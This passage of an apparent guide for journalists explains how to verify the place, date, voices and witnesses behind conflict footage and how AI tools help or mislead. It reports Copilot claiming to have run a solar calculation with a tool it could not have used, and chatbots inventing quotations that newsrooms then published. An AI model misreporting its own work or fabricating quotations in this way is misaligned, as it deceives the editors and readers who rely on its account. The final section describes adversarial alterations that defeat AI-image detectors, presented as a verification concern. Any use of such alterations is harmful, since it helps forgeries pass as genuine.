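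Free satellite imagery is often years old, so a mismatch with the picture doesn't always rule a place out. A warehouse in the picture, for example, may have been built after the satellite image was taken. The verifier has to check the date of the imagery before rejecting a place because a building is missing, and should prefer to compare features that change slowly, such as mountains.

The map used to check a location may be false. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that someone had hidden on Yandex Maps under copied squares of fake forest. The repeated pattern revealed the edit, and imagery from other providers showed the buildings and paved areas underneath. A program that checked a picture of the site only against Yandex would have found trees there and rejected the correct location.

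Tight framing is often the hardest problem, because people who film an attack point the camera at the damage. A close view of rubble or graves may contain nothing that is visible in satellite images. A better model won't help if the picture contains too little information, so it makes sense to ask the witness for the rest of the video or a second photo from the same place.

Signs need particular care because text is the easiest clue to fake. Anyone can hang up a sign or edit one into a picture. Yet the models in 澎湃新闻's test all turned to readable text first when a picture had any, as most people would. In the port clip, the verifier should use the pharmacy's name to choose where to look, then use the river, silos and street layout to check that she has found the right place.

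### Why the matches have to be checkable

Even the best models in Bellingcat's latest round of tests placed some photos within a kilometre of the true location and others far from it, and the coordinates look equally exact in both cases. A newsroom therefore also needs to see which features were matched. A usable record has stills from the video with each feature marked, the same features marked on a dated satellite image, and the coordinates. A colleague who doubts that the trees match can then check whether the kerb and the building are enough without them, which she couldn't do from coordinates alone, even if the tool is usually accurate.

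The record also matters when someone disputes the result. Grok's answers placed the Minab video in Peshawar and then in Kabul. The journalists who had matched the kerb, the trees and the walls could show those matches to anyone, but a newsroom with only another chatbot's answer would have had nothing else to set against Grok's.

Investigators can still use these tools to find candidate locations. In April 2025, Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, thought that models had improved dramatically at geolocation since 2023, but he did not expect them to take over his team's job. He compared the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one, and added that "either way you've got to check if your peaks are stiff", in a remark that the software developer Simon Willison posted on his blog (Willison, 2025).

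## Finding when a picture was taken

Once the verifier knows where someone took a picture, she can use the place to work out when. She usually starts with the earliest and latest possible times and tries to narrow the range. For the port clip, the range might run from last month, when the crane went up, to the Telegram upload at 19:29 tonight. She still has to rule out every other night since the crane arrived.

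### What each kind of evidence can date

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| File metadata | The moment of capture, to the second | The camera's clock may be wrong, and anyone can edit the data |
| Earliest known upload | The latest possible time | There may be an earlier copy that the search missed |
| Weather records | Which days don't fit | The weather station may be far away, and common weather fits many days |
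| Satellite images | A range between two images that differ | The images may be months apart |
| Construction | An earliest date from something new, or a latest date from something since demolished | A building may be visible long before it officially opens |
| Vegetation and clothing | A season | Seasons vary from year to year, and a T-shirt may suit half the year |
| Shadows | The hour if the date is known, or two possible dates if the hour is known | The place may be wrong or the ground may slope, and shadows never show the year |

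Metadata is the most precise evidence in the table and among the easiest to fake. In *Validating the Contextual Information of Outdoor Images for Photo Misuse Detection*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2018) assume that someone who misuses a photo will change its metadata to fit the false claim. Unsigned metadata that matches the caption is therefore weak evidence that the caption is true. A mismatch is more informative, though a difference of a few whole hours may only mean that the owner never reset the camera's clock after a flight.

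Weather helps more to date a picture when it was unusual. If it rained on 6 of the last 60 days, a wet street narrows the date to those six days and perhaps the mornings after them, while a dry street still leaves 54 possible days.

Using satellite images to date a photo takes some care. Suppose an image from 3 March shows a warehouse intact and one from 11 March shows a crater in its place. A photo of the crater must have been taken after the first image, and a photo of the intact warehouse must have been taken before the second. The images don't show which day the strike happened.

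The video of killings in Cameroon, which BBC Africa Eye located from a ridge of mountains, is a good example of how these methods work together. The Intercept (2018) reported that the BBC and Amnesty International dated the killings to between 20 March and 5 April 2015. Satellite images put the video between November 2014 and February 2016, because one structure in it was built after the first date and another was gone by the second. A footpath in the video was visible only in the hot, dry months from January to April. The soldiers' shadows then narrowed the range to about two weeks. The shadows alone would also have fitted dates in September and the same weeks in any other year, but the footpath ruled out September and the satellite images ruled out the other years.

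### Calculating a date from a shadow

A vertical pole and its shadow form two sides of a right-angled triangle, which gives the sun's elevation, its angle above the horizon:

tan(elevation) = height ÷ shadow length

The verifier needs only the ratio of the object's height to its shadow's length, so she can measure both in pixels. CyLab's tutorial *Shadow analysis #2* measures a dustbin at 388 pixels and its shadow at 394, which gives a solar elevation of 44.56°. This works only if the camera shows both lengths at the same scale, so Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021) requires flat ground, little lens distortion, and an object and shadow roughly at right angles to the camera.

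A second formula connects the elevation to the place, date and time:

sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

The declination represents the date. It is the latitude where the sun is directly overhead at noon, and it moves between about 23.4° north in June and 23.4° south in December. The hour angle represents the time of day. It is zero at solar noon, when the sun is highest, and changes by 15° an hour.

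Suppose a 2 m pole at 27° N, roughly the latitude of Minab, casts a 2 m shadow at solar noon. The tangent of the elevation is 1, so the elevation is 45°. With an hour angle of zero, and the sun to the south, the second formula reduces to:

elevation = 90° − latitude + declination

So 45 = 90 − 27 + declination, and the declination is −18°. The sun reaches that declination twice a year, once moving south and once moving north. The formulas in *General Solar Position Calculations*, from NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, give dates of about 14 November and 29 January. A simpler approximation in Sandia National Laboratories' *Basic Solar Position Models* gives 10 November and 30 January. Because the approximation is four days off in November, the longer formula or a proper calculator is worth using.

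Most investigators use SunCalc, a website that shows the sun's position and the length of shadows for any place, date and time. They usually know the date and want the hour. Bellingcat tested the method on a photo from Jerusalem and got 09:37, while the camera had recorded 09:43. Every shadow length occurs once in the morning and once in the afternoon, so the investigator also has to check which way the shadow points.

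### How small errors move the date

In the example, the declination changes by about 0.27° a day, so a 1° error in elevation shifts the estimated date by about four days. Measuring the 2 m shadow wrong by 7 cm is enough to cause that error. The same 1° error shifts the date by two or three days near the equinoxes, but can shift it by more than two weeks near the solstices, when the sun's noon height hardly changes from day to day.

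Errors of several degrees are normal. Li, Qu and colleagues' program ImageGuard estimates the sun's position from one object and its shadow, correcting for the camera's tilt. On about 200 phone photos, its average error in the sun's elevation was 2.98°. An error of that size either way would widen the answer in the example to 3–27 November or 16 January–9 February. Sloping ground and leaning objects add to the error by up to the angle of the slope or lean. Someone who visits the spot can measure the slope and correct for it.

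Getting the location wrong can distort the date as much as a wrong measurement. If the pole were really at 32° N, about 550 km further north, the declination would be −13° and the dates would be about 28 October and 15 February. The verifier could detect such an error from the calculation only if the result were impossible. At 19° N, for example, the same shadow would require a declination of −26°, which the sun never reaches.

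The hour matters even more, except around noon. In a video still from Yemen that Bellingcat examined, a man's shadow was 1.74 times his height at 16:14. It would have been 1.51 times his height fifteen minutes earlier and 2.02 times fifteen minutes later. In each case the sun's elevation changes by about 3.6°, which would move the date in the pole example by roughly two weeks. The verifier must also convert clock time to solar time. In Minab in mid-November, solar noon is at about 11:26 by Iranian clocks, according to NOAA's formulas.

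If the hour is unknown, the verifier can use the shadow's length and direction together to work out both the sun's declination and the time of day. CyLab's *Shadow analysis #1* used this method to date a photo correctly to 13:13 on 18 March 2025. But to measure the direction, the verifier needs to know which way the camera was facing, which she can normally find out only by matching the scene to a map.

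### Checking a claimed date

Newsrooms more often need to test a claimed date than to find an unknown one. Testing is easier because the caption supplies details that would otherwise be missing, such as the time and place. Li, Qu and colleagues give the example of an explosion video that people said was from Xuzhou, China, on 15 June 2017. At the claimed time, 16:50, the sun there would have been 29.1° above the horizon, but the shadows in the video put it between 52° and 58°. The video was from Baoding, another Chinese city, two months earlier.

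In the researchers' test, ImageGuard accepted 92.5% of true claims and missed 8.5% of false ones. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because the researchers seem to have set the thresholds on the same photos. They also picked the false dates at random from a whole year, so most were far from the true date and easier to catch. The program could detect a false date that was at least 13 days out for a photo taken in New York at noon on 21 March, but the error had to be at least 48 days for one taken at 9 a.m. on 21 June.

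No shadow test can tell whether footage was shot on the claimed date or on the same date a year earlier, because the sun is in practically the same position. This is a serious problem when people reuse footage from earlier rounds of the same conflict. The verifier then has to rely on finding an older copy of the footage or something that changed at the site.

Other programs learn to compare a whole scene with its claimed time, without measuring shadows. *Content-Aware Detection of Temporal Metadata Manipulation* (Padilha, Salem and colleagues, 2021) describes one that uses a picture and its known location to judge whether the claimed hour and month are plausible. It was right 81.1% of the time, up from 59.0% for earlier work.

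### How well models date pictures

The most direct test of vision-language models is by Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSpot*. They collected 1,455 photos from 80 countries, avoiding landmarks and readable text, and asked each model for the place, season, month and local time. Geology and geography graduates answered the same questions as experts. These are some of the results:

| | Right country | Right season | Right month | Time within an hour |
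|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.9% | 86.6% | 46.1% | 57.9% |
| o4-mini | 71.8% | 65.8% | 48.2% | 23.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 68.3% | 58.0% | 38.9% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 77.6% | 51.1% | 24.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.0% | 47.2% | 19.2% | 29.4% |

Gemini beat the experts at naming the country but was far behind them on every question about time. o4-mini was slightly better than the experts at identifying the month, although the paper concludes that models trail experts on all the time questions. The best model at estimating the hour, GLM, was within an hour for a third of the photos, compared with more than half for the experts.

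The models' mistakes suggest that they were not using the sun's position. For pictures taken at night, their answers clustered around popular times such as 20:30. They also confused sunrise with sunset, once producing an error of about 11 hours. When the main clue was the sun or shadows, GPT-5-mini got the season right 60.5% of the time but the hour less than 25% of the time. The models were also overconfident about exact times. GPT-5.2, the newest of them, is now about a year old, and current models may well do better, as they do at geolocation.

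Even Gemini's locations were typically about 890 km from the true location. An error of that size due north would move the November date in the pole example by more than three weeks, and due south it would leave no date that fits.

Specialised software does somewhat better than guessing. In *GT-Loc*, Shatwell, Dave and colleagues (2025) trained a model on dated photos and tested it on outdoor webcams it had not seen. Its average error was 1.4 months and 2.7 hours, compared with 3 months and 6 hours for random guesses. But its training pictures included other webcams from the same collection, and it does not estimate the year.

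Models seem to be better at estimating the year. *A Matter of Time* (Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer, 2025) found that vision-language models represent time in chronological order, which lets software place a picture on a timeline. In *GTPred* (Li, Chen and Wang, 2026), 15 models without internet access estimated the year and place of 370 photos spanning more than 120 years. Gemini 3 Pro did best, scoring 0.876 out of 1 for the year and 0.853 for the place. The year score falls gradually as the error grows, so 0.876 doesn't mean that 87.6% of the years were correct. Cars, clothes and film quality help place a photo in the 1960s, but they can't show whether a photo of a strike was taken last June or this June.

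### Searching news archives for the event

News reports of an event can also help date a picture of it. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for pictures that reverse image search can't trace. The system searches about 89,000 articles that The New York Times and The Guardian published between 2010 and 2023. A language model first writes captions for pictures that might illustrate each article. The system finds the captions that best match the picture and ranks the articles by place. For dates, it also groups articles that share a place and were published around the same time, and ranks the groups. It takes the predicted date and place from the top article.

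On a test set of New York Times photos, the system got the exact date right 3.2% of the time and the exact place 30%. Giving the top three articles to a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL, raised these figures to 4.8% and 35.5%. Matching the exact date is a strict test, and many wrong dates moved closer to the true one. But the articles sometimes misled the model. In a sample of 50 photos, they corrected five wrong locations and made six correct ones wrong.

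Dates are harder to establish than places, partly because protests, floods and funerals recur in the same city. A picture of a crowd in a particular square may match articles from ten different years. The chatbots in the Tow Center's test did worse on dates than on places. According to Columbia Journalism Review, most of them recognised the Vatican in a photo of Pope Leo XIV but mistook him for one of his predecessors, so they got the date wrong.

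A larger archive and a stronger model would probably help NewsRECON with old footage that has a new caption. But the system could still match a bystander's picture of an explosion an hour ago only to reports of older events, the same problem Grok had with the Minab video.

### Running a solar calculation and claiming to have run one

When Copilot wrongly placed the Myanmar earthquake photo in Moscow, it also dated the photo to 23 June 2025. It claimed to have used "solar position modeling" and Shadow Finder, a free Bellingcat tool.

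Shadow Finder can't find a date because the user has to supply one, so Copilot's account would not have supported its answer even if Copilot had run the tool. Bellingcat's *ShadowFinder* explains that the user enters an object's height, the length of its shadow, and the date and time. The tool then draws a bright band on a world map through all the places where the sun would cast such a shadow at that moment. When the sun is 45° above the horizon, the band is a ring about 10,000 km across. Bellingcat's *Shadow Finder*, a guide to the tool, adds that the map also marks places within a 20% error band, because the measurements may not be exact. An investigator who already knows where a picture was taken can enter a claimed date and check whether the ring passes through that place.

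A chatbot that can run code may do a real solar calculation, in which case the arithmetic is unlikely to be wrong. NOAA's *Solar Calculation Details* describes its sunrise and sunset times as theoretically accurate to within a minute at most latitudes. Errors are more likely in the inputs: which object the chatbot measured, where it marked the end of the shadow, and which place and hour it assumed.

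An editor should therefore ask for those inputs and enter them in SunCalc herself, which takes a couple of minutes. If the chatbot can't mark the two ends of the shadow on the picture, she should assume it hasn't done the calculation. She can also catch some made-up answers with the noon formula alone. At 27° N on 21 June, the noon sun is about 86° above the horizon and a 2 m pole casts a shadow about 13 cm long, so an answer that combines that place and date with a long midday shadow must be wrong.

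## Witness accounts, voices and identities

The place and time of the port clip don't show what caused the flash, so the verifier asks the Telegram user what he saw. He replies with a 40-second voice message in his local dialect, giving his name and describing a missile coming in low over the river. The verifier can now use software to try to answer four separate questions about the message: whether a person is really speaking, whether the transcript and translation match his words, whether he is who he claims to be, and whether his account is true.

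A message can come from an official account even if the voice in it is AI-generated. Early in the 2026 Iran war, the Israeli prime minister's official account posted a 72-second video in which Netanyahu seemed to urge Iranians, in Farsi, to take to the streets. Netanyahu doesn't speak Farsi, and Spanish fact-checkers found that the pictures were real but the audio was AI-generated, according to the EBU. A detector that flagged the voice would have been right, but it would not have shown that the post came from his official account.

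A supposed leak of two FlyDubai pilots arguing, which circulated that October, combined real audio with pictures apparently made with AI. Lead Stories found that the audio came from a 2017 road-rage video. A voice detector could have correctly classified it as human speech, but that would not have shown that the story was false.

### Detecting a synthetic voice

Synthetic-speech detectors, like picture detectors, learn from examples labelled genuine or fake. Many cut a recording into windows of about four seconds, score each one and average the scores. Some use measurements that phoneticians understand, such as formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth that make "ah" sound different from "ee". Others learn their own distinguishing features from the raw sound wave, or from the output of a large network already trained on ordinary speech. Researchers usually report the equal error rate,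 which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

Three free detectors did about as badly on the audio in Deepfake-Eval-2024 as the free picture detectors had. Chandra and colleagues report AUCs of 0.43, 0.53 and 0.58, down from at least 0.99 on the tests in the detectors' original publications. The detector that scored 0.58 labelled nearly every clip fake. The best commercial tool had an AUC of 0.93 and was 89% accurate, but it missed 16% of the fakes.

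That result may make the commercial tools look better than they are. When the labellers couldn't trace a recording, they counted it as fake only if it sounded fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed, so the test probably leaves out some of the fakes that fool such detectors. Retraining brought one free detector to 86%. The retrained detectors were still about 18% less accurate on clips with background music, 8% less accurate on clips with background noise and 7% less accurate on speech in languages other than English.

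Phone calls remove much of the acoustic evidence. An ordinary narrowband call keeps only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, then compresses what is left. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) built a detector from 36 acoustic measurements, and its error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% on compressed recordings. The error rate of a version with only four measurements, all of the lowest formant, rose from 17.0% to 22.9%. This increase was smaller mainly because the simpler version was already less accurate before compression. Compression can also make detectors mistake genuine speech for fake. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found that two compression methods at low bitrates mostly caused errors on genuine speech.

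Detectors can do much better on calls if their developers train them on calls. Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, had 80 people act out honest and fraudulent conversations with call-centre agents, using AI voices for the fraud. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the genuine speech, one of their systems caught 88% of the fakes fed straight into the phone and 76% of those played through a loudspeaker. A flag was therefore at least 76 times as probable for a fake as for a genuine voice, which makes it stronger evidence than a flag from any of the picture detectors in Yu and colleagues' test. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, had trained this system on fakes sent through real phone calls, and systems trained only on the usual collections did far worse. A newsroom often can't find out how the detector it is buying was trained. Podonos, which runs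 a public ranking of voice detectors, has released phone-quality versions of its test, but no results had been published by November, according to a vendor's paper from that month, *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026).

The loudspeaker result matters because leaked recordings often arrive that way. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes cases from a rapid-response group that WITNESS runs for journalists and fact-checkers. One involved an alleged WhatsApp conversation in which Evo Morales, the former president of Bolivia, planned to disrupt an election. The analysts received a recording of the leak playing on another device.

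In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected real and fake speech by 180 public figures, in 14 languages, from seven social platforms. Most of the detectors they tested had been nearly perfect on a standard test from 2019, but had error rates between 40% and 50% on the new recordings. The lowest error rate after retraining was 27.7%. Results also varied widely by language. One detector had an error rate of 1.4% on Hebrew and 80% on French, although the samples for some languages were small.

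Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, ran 11 detectors on synthetic speech in 66 languages. One caught 99.97% of the Farsi fakes and another caught 0.01%. The first detector's high catch rate doesn't by itself make it a good choice for a desk covering Iran, because at the same threshold it had flagged 41% of the genuine recordings in the tests used for calibration. The 66-language collection contains no genuine speech, so it can't be used to measure how many real Farsi speakers the detector would flag.

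A witness's distress might raise the score too. *Too Emotional to Be Fake?* (Chen and Koppisetti, 2026) compared speech with a steady emotion to speech in which the emotion changes partway through. In one set of genuine conversations, the change raised the false positive rate by up to 24.4 percentage points. This is weak evidence about current commercial tools, because all seven detectors were trained on the 2019 data and most already did worse than guessing on that set. It is still a good reason to test a tool on real interviews with frightened people before using it on a frightened witness.

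If a detector finds no AI, the speaker could still be an impersonator. For public figures, analysts can compare the voice with authentic recordings, and in the Morales case a native Spanish linguist used rhythm and grammar to help confirm that a recording was genuine. Analysts will rarely have authentic recordings of an unknown eyewitness. Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, found that conversational speech was consistently among the hardest kinds to check. They advise against relying on detection alone for high-stakes decisions, which seems right for a voice message from a stranger.

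### Transcribing and translating the words

Most newsrooms now transcribe interviews by machine. The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which adds up the wrong, missing and extra words and divides by the number of words the person spoke. A transcript with a low rate can still contain a serious mistake. If a witness says "They did not fire from the school" and the transcript drops "not", the error rate is only 14%.

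The error rate depends heavily on the dialect. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested 11 dictation systems and found error rates below 5% for several European languages but between 48.8% and 61.8% for Emirati Arabic. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so some of those errors may only be different spellings of the right word. Other tests also found high error rates on dialects from places where eyewitness accounts matter a great deal. The best system overall in *Almieyar* (2026) had an error rate of 34.9% on North African dialects, and the best of 14 models in *Arab Voices* (2026) had 27% on one Yemeni dialect and 69% on one from northern Iraq.

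Evidence is mixed on whether stress in a speaker's voice makes automatic transcription less accurate. *ASR for Affective Speech* (2026) reports more errors on emotional speech, mostly word substitutions, but the speech was synthetic. In one collection of recordings in *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), the error rate was 22.8% for angry speech and 36.3% for neutral speech, perhaps because more of the neutral remarks were very short. Someone hiding from soldiers will probably whisper, and whispering is clearly a problem. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, 13 of 16 whispered English clips had an error rate above 30% on at least one system.

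Speech recognisers also invent text. They use a language model to write the words, and it tends to produce likely text when the audio is uninformative. The best-known evidence is *Careless Whisper*, a 2024 study of OpenAI's free recogniser, Whisper, by Koenecke and colleagues. They ran more than 13,000 clips of speech through it, many from people with aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had said, and 38% of these phrases were harmful, for example because they added violence. Invented phrases were more common for speakers who paused for longer.

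Later tests have looked at recordings with no speech at all, where any text is an invention. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, compared Whisper's large-v3 model with a Malay version whose developers had trained it on non-speech sound to stop it from inventing text:

| | Whisper large-v3 | Malay version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote words over room noise | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| Wrote words over music | 97.0% | 31.0% |
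| Wrote words over other sounds | 89.9% | 9.3% |
| Recovered a phrase that someone really said | 69.8% | 41.1% |

The Malay version adds fewer words that nobody said, but it also leaves out more real speech. When a clip contained the same words several times in a row, it dropped them in 58% of cases, and witnesses to an attack repeat themselves. Zolkepli then trained a version on both kinds of example. It produced words for only 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered more real phrases than large-v3. But it still produced words for nearly half of the real recordings without a voice.

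Newer recognisers have the same fault. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three of them wrote text for between 25% and 29% of the noise clips. The type of recording matters even more than the model. Zolkepli searched existing collections for obvious inventions and runaway repetition, and found at least one of these faults in 54.7% of noisy YouTube clips, 0.39% of conference calls and 0.05% of parliamentary speeches. Bystanders' videos, with their long stretches of wind, sirens and distant shouting, are much more like the YouTube clips.

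Machine translation can make transcription errors harder to notice by turning a garbled sentence into a fluent one. Someone who knows the dialect should listen to the original audio of any sentence the editor plans to quote.

### Quotations that nobody said

Chatbots can also invent quotations when reporters use them to summarise or search a text. On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article that attributed quotations to a software engineer, Scott Shambaugh, that he had not said. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), dated two days later, retracted the article and explained that an AI tool had generated the quotations.

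*AI in journalism*, a running list by Tobitt (2026) for the trade publication Press Gazette, includes the reporter's account of what happened. He was ill and wanted a tool to pull exact quotations out of Shambaugh's blog post. The tool would not process the post because it described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He somehow ended up with a paraphrase in his notes and didn't check it against the blog before publishing. Ars Technica fired him and has since barred staff from using AI to extract or summarise anything they attribute to a named source.

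Other papers made similar mistakes that spring. The New York Times published an AI summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a remark he had made, and took more than two weeks to correct it. At the Danish newspaper Berlingske, a journalist used a tool to summarise experts' quotations from an earlier article but never gave it the article, so the tool made up the results.

A simple program could have caught the Ars Technica error by searching the source text for the exact words of the quotation. Such a search takes a second, and its result is deterministic, unlike a chatbot's assurance. For an audio interview, a timestamped transcript lets an editor find the quotation and play that part of the recording.

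### Witnesses and authors who don't exist

Editors have also published articles by invented authors. In 2025 several publications, including Wired and Business Insider, removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a supposed freelance journalist, over concerns that AI had written them. Most of her articles quoted named people whom Press Gazette couldn't trace. Business Insider then reviewed its other first-person essays and removed 38 in total over doubts about who had written them or whether they were true.

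The case of "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, is closer to that of a witness, because Forbes, Vice, Glamour and other outlets quoted her as a source more than 30 times within a few months. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, removed her profile after her details turned out to be false. Governments use the same method. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes an operation based in Iran that used seven fictitious authors to try to place almost 100 articles, and used ChatGPT to revise the English. OpenAI exposed it in October.

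In the cases Tobitt describes, editors mostly became suspicious for reasons that had little to do with the prose. Wired noticed Blanchard's unusual request for payment. At the Mississippi Free Press, an author's invoice carried a different name, and the editor then found that the author's social media links were dead and the portrait was AI-generated. An editor at The Local, a Toronto magazine, exposed the freelancer Victoria Goldiee by contacting people she had quoted, who denied speaking to her.

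Software can help with some of this by searching for the portrait or looking up when an account first appeared. The results have to be read in light of who the person claims to be. A therapist with a practice should have left traces, so finding none is suspicious. But many genuine eyewitnesses have hardly any public presence, and some have deleted their accounts for their own safety, so the desk learns very little if it finds nothing about the Telegram user. It would learn more from a live call in which he walks to the window and shows the silos, though the verifier should first ask whether that would put him in danger.

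### Scoring whether an account is true

A witness could still be lying even if he exists, his voice is real and the translation is correct. Some developers claim their software can detect lies from a person's words, voice or face.

People are barely better than chance at telling lies from truths. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined about 200 studies and found that people judge correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Programs can do better on material like their training data. Loconte and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal Lie Detection Using Large Language Models*, trained a language model on true and false statements about opinions, memories and plans. It was right nearly 80% of the time on new statements of the same kinds. When they trained it on two kinds and tested it on the third, it did little better than guessing. It had apparently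 learned how people lie in a particular exercise, which doesn't help it judge an eyewitness account of, for example, an explosion.

Another problem with the evidence on faces and voices is that researchers seldom know who was really lying. For *Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data* (2015), Pérez-Rosas and colleagues collected 121 courtroom clips and labeled them largely by verdict. Their programs, which used words and gestures, were right 60% to 75% of the time. But the researchers trained and tested the programs on the same small collection, and a program trained on verdicts partly learns to predict whom courts believe.

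Even a tool that correctly classified 80% of liars and 80% of honest people would not be accurate enough. If 5% of witnesses were lying, it would flag nearly five honest witnesses for every liar it caught. It also would not detect honest mistakes, such as a resident mistaking a grain-dust explosion for a missile.

A program that treats inconsistency as a sign of lying might well wrongly flag a disproportionate number of survivors. Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002), in *Discrepancies in Autobiographical Memories*, interviewed Kosovan and Bosnian refugees in Britain twice about the same events. Their accounts commonly changed between interviews, mostly in minor details, and for people with severe post-traumatic stress, the number of changes grew with the time between interviews. The program would penalise these people for a symptom. If their voices also shift between calm and panic, a synthetic-speech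 detector might flag them too, and the two errors would seem to confirm each other.

Editors already judge witnesses by instinct, with an accuracy of about 54% and with prejudices of their own, and defenders of such tools can point to this. But an editor can learn to distrust her instinct, while a score of 83% looks like a measurement and is therefore harder to doubt. A more modest proposal is to use the scores only to decide whom to question further. This would avoid rejecting anyone outright, but traumatised people would face the hardest questioning.

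The most useful proposal is for software to analyse what a witness said instead of how they said it. A program can turn a long account into a list of details for a verifier to check, such as the direction of the missile, the time of the power cut and the name of the neighbour who was hurt. It doesn't rate the witness. This seems to be the only kind of automated testimony analysis that a newsroom should adopt.

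### What other accounts add

Checking those details usually means finding other people who were there. Their accounts, like a second detector, add much only if they are independent. Suppose the editor initially thinks a missile strike and a grain dust explosion are equally likely, and residents are three times as likely to report a missile if one hit the port as if grain dust exploded. One account of a missile raises the chance of a strike to 75%, and three independent accounts raise it to 96%. If the second and third residents are only repeating what they read on Telegram, the chance stays at 75%.

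The verifier should ask each witness what they had seen or read before the call, and ask about details that nobody has posted online. Even witnesses who have never communicated can make the same mistake, because people in a city at war expect a missile when they hear a loud bang. Three residents can establish quite well that there was an explosion and when it happened, but the desk needs a different kind of evidence, such as debris, to establish the cause.

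Recordings can corroborate an account too. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if the bang in the port clip comes three seconds after the flash, the phone was roughly a kilometre from the blast. The verifier can check on a map whether the balcony is that far away. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate claimed that a video of him making controversial promises was a deepfake. anlen (2025), in *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*, cites the several camera angles, the large crowd and the sign language interpreter as evidence that the event was real. Video generators have improved since then, so several angles are weaker evidence than they were, but a reporter can still phone people from the crowd.

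The Berkeley Protocol, published in 2020 by the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN's human rights office, sets standards for human rights investigators who use publicly available online material to investigate possible crimes. Investigators must examine the source, the file and the content separately, and look for outside corroboration even when a video is convincing. They also have to consider the safety of the people who posted the material or appear in it. When they save a file, they record its web address, the time they collected it and its hash, so that a court can later confirm that nobody has changed it.

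A newsroom can do much the same with the resident's voice message by keeping the original audio, a timestamped transcript, the name of the person who checked the translation, and a note of what the resident had read before he spoke. If someone later accuses him of lying, the editor can show which parts of his account other evidence supports and which rest on his word alone.

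## Deliberate manipulation of verification tools and their results

Compression, a photo filter or a slogan on a shirt can cause a wrong result by accident, but people also cause wrong results deliberately, with one of two aims. A propagandist may want a generated video of a missile hitting a port to pass as genuine, or an official may want a resident's genuine video of a strike to look fake so that they can deny the strike happened.

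The first aim usually takes some skill, because the propagandist has to make the tool give a wrong answer, as Horshack did when he got a Nikon camera to sign pictures it had not taken. The second can be technical too, as when someone forges a watermark on a real photo, but it doesn't have to be. The official's supporters can share a false positive that a tool produced by itself, run a tool on a file it can't analyse, or make up a result, and people apparently did all three during the 2026 Iran war.

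### Altered pictures that mislead detectors

Someone who knows how a detector calculates its score can change a picture slightly to push the score in the wrong direction. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. For *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) made adversarial examples from 24,000 pictures. In their main tests, each colour value could change by at most 16 or 32 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Random noise of the same size misled the detectors far less.

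Researchers altered real pictures to look fake and fakes to look real. With full knowledge of a detector and a limit of 16 steps, they reduced the AUC to 0.00 for five of seven detectors and to 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two. An AUC near 0 means that a detector rated nearly every fake as less likely to be fake than nearly every real picture.

Outsiders rarely have such knowledge of a commercial tool, so the researchers also tested alterations developed on other detectors. Alterations based on a single detector mostly worked only on detectors of similar design. Those based on six detectors at once also worked on the seventh, whatever its design, and reduced its AUC to between 0.02 and 0.36. The table shows the results of testing alterations based on all seven against five detectors that other teams had trained.

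| Detector | AUC on unaltered pictures | AUC on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 |

The paper's "attack success rates" of 20% to 81% for these detectors measure the relative fall in AUC, not the share of altered pictures that went undetected. In a small test of commercial tools, Sightengine recognised 33 of 50 AI pictures before the alterations and none afterwards, while Hive recognised 30 before and 22 afterwards.

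Eddoubi and colleagues don't describe the alterations as invisible, and JPEG compression weakened them considerably for some detectors, though not for others. But an editor can't rely on a messaging app to remove them. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) found that altered pictures still evaded detectors after the kind of processing that social platforms apply to uploads. Asking for the original file doesn't help either, since a forger can supply the altered picture as the original.

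### Defences against altered pictures

The standard defence in machine learning is to train a system on both altered and ordinary examples. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that this usually ruined AI-image detectors. In most tests, even on unaltered pictures, accuracy fell to about 50% or slightly more, which is close to guessing. The same training did not ruin a network that distinguished dogs from cats. One likely reason is that the traces of AI generation are themselves faint patterns, so a detector that learns to ignore faint changes may also learn to ignore the traces.

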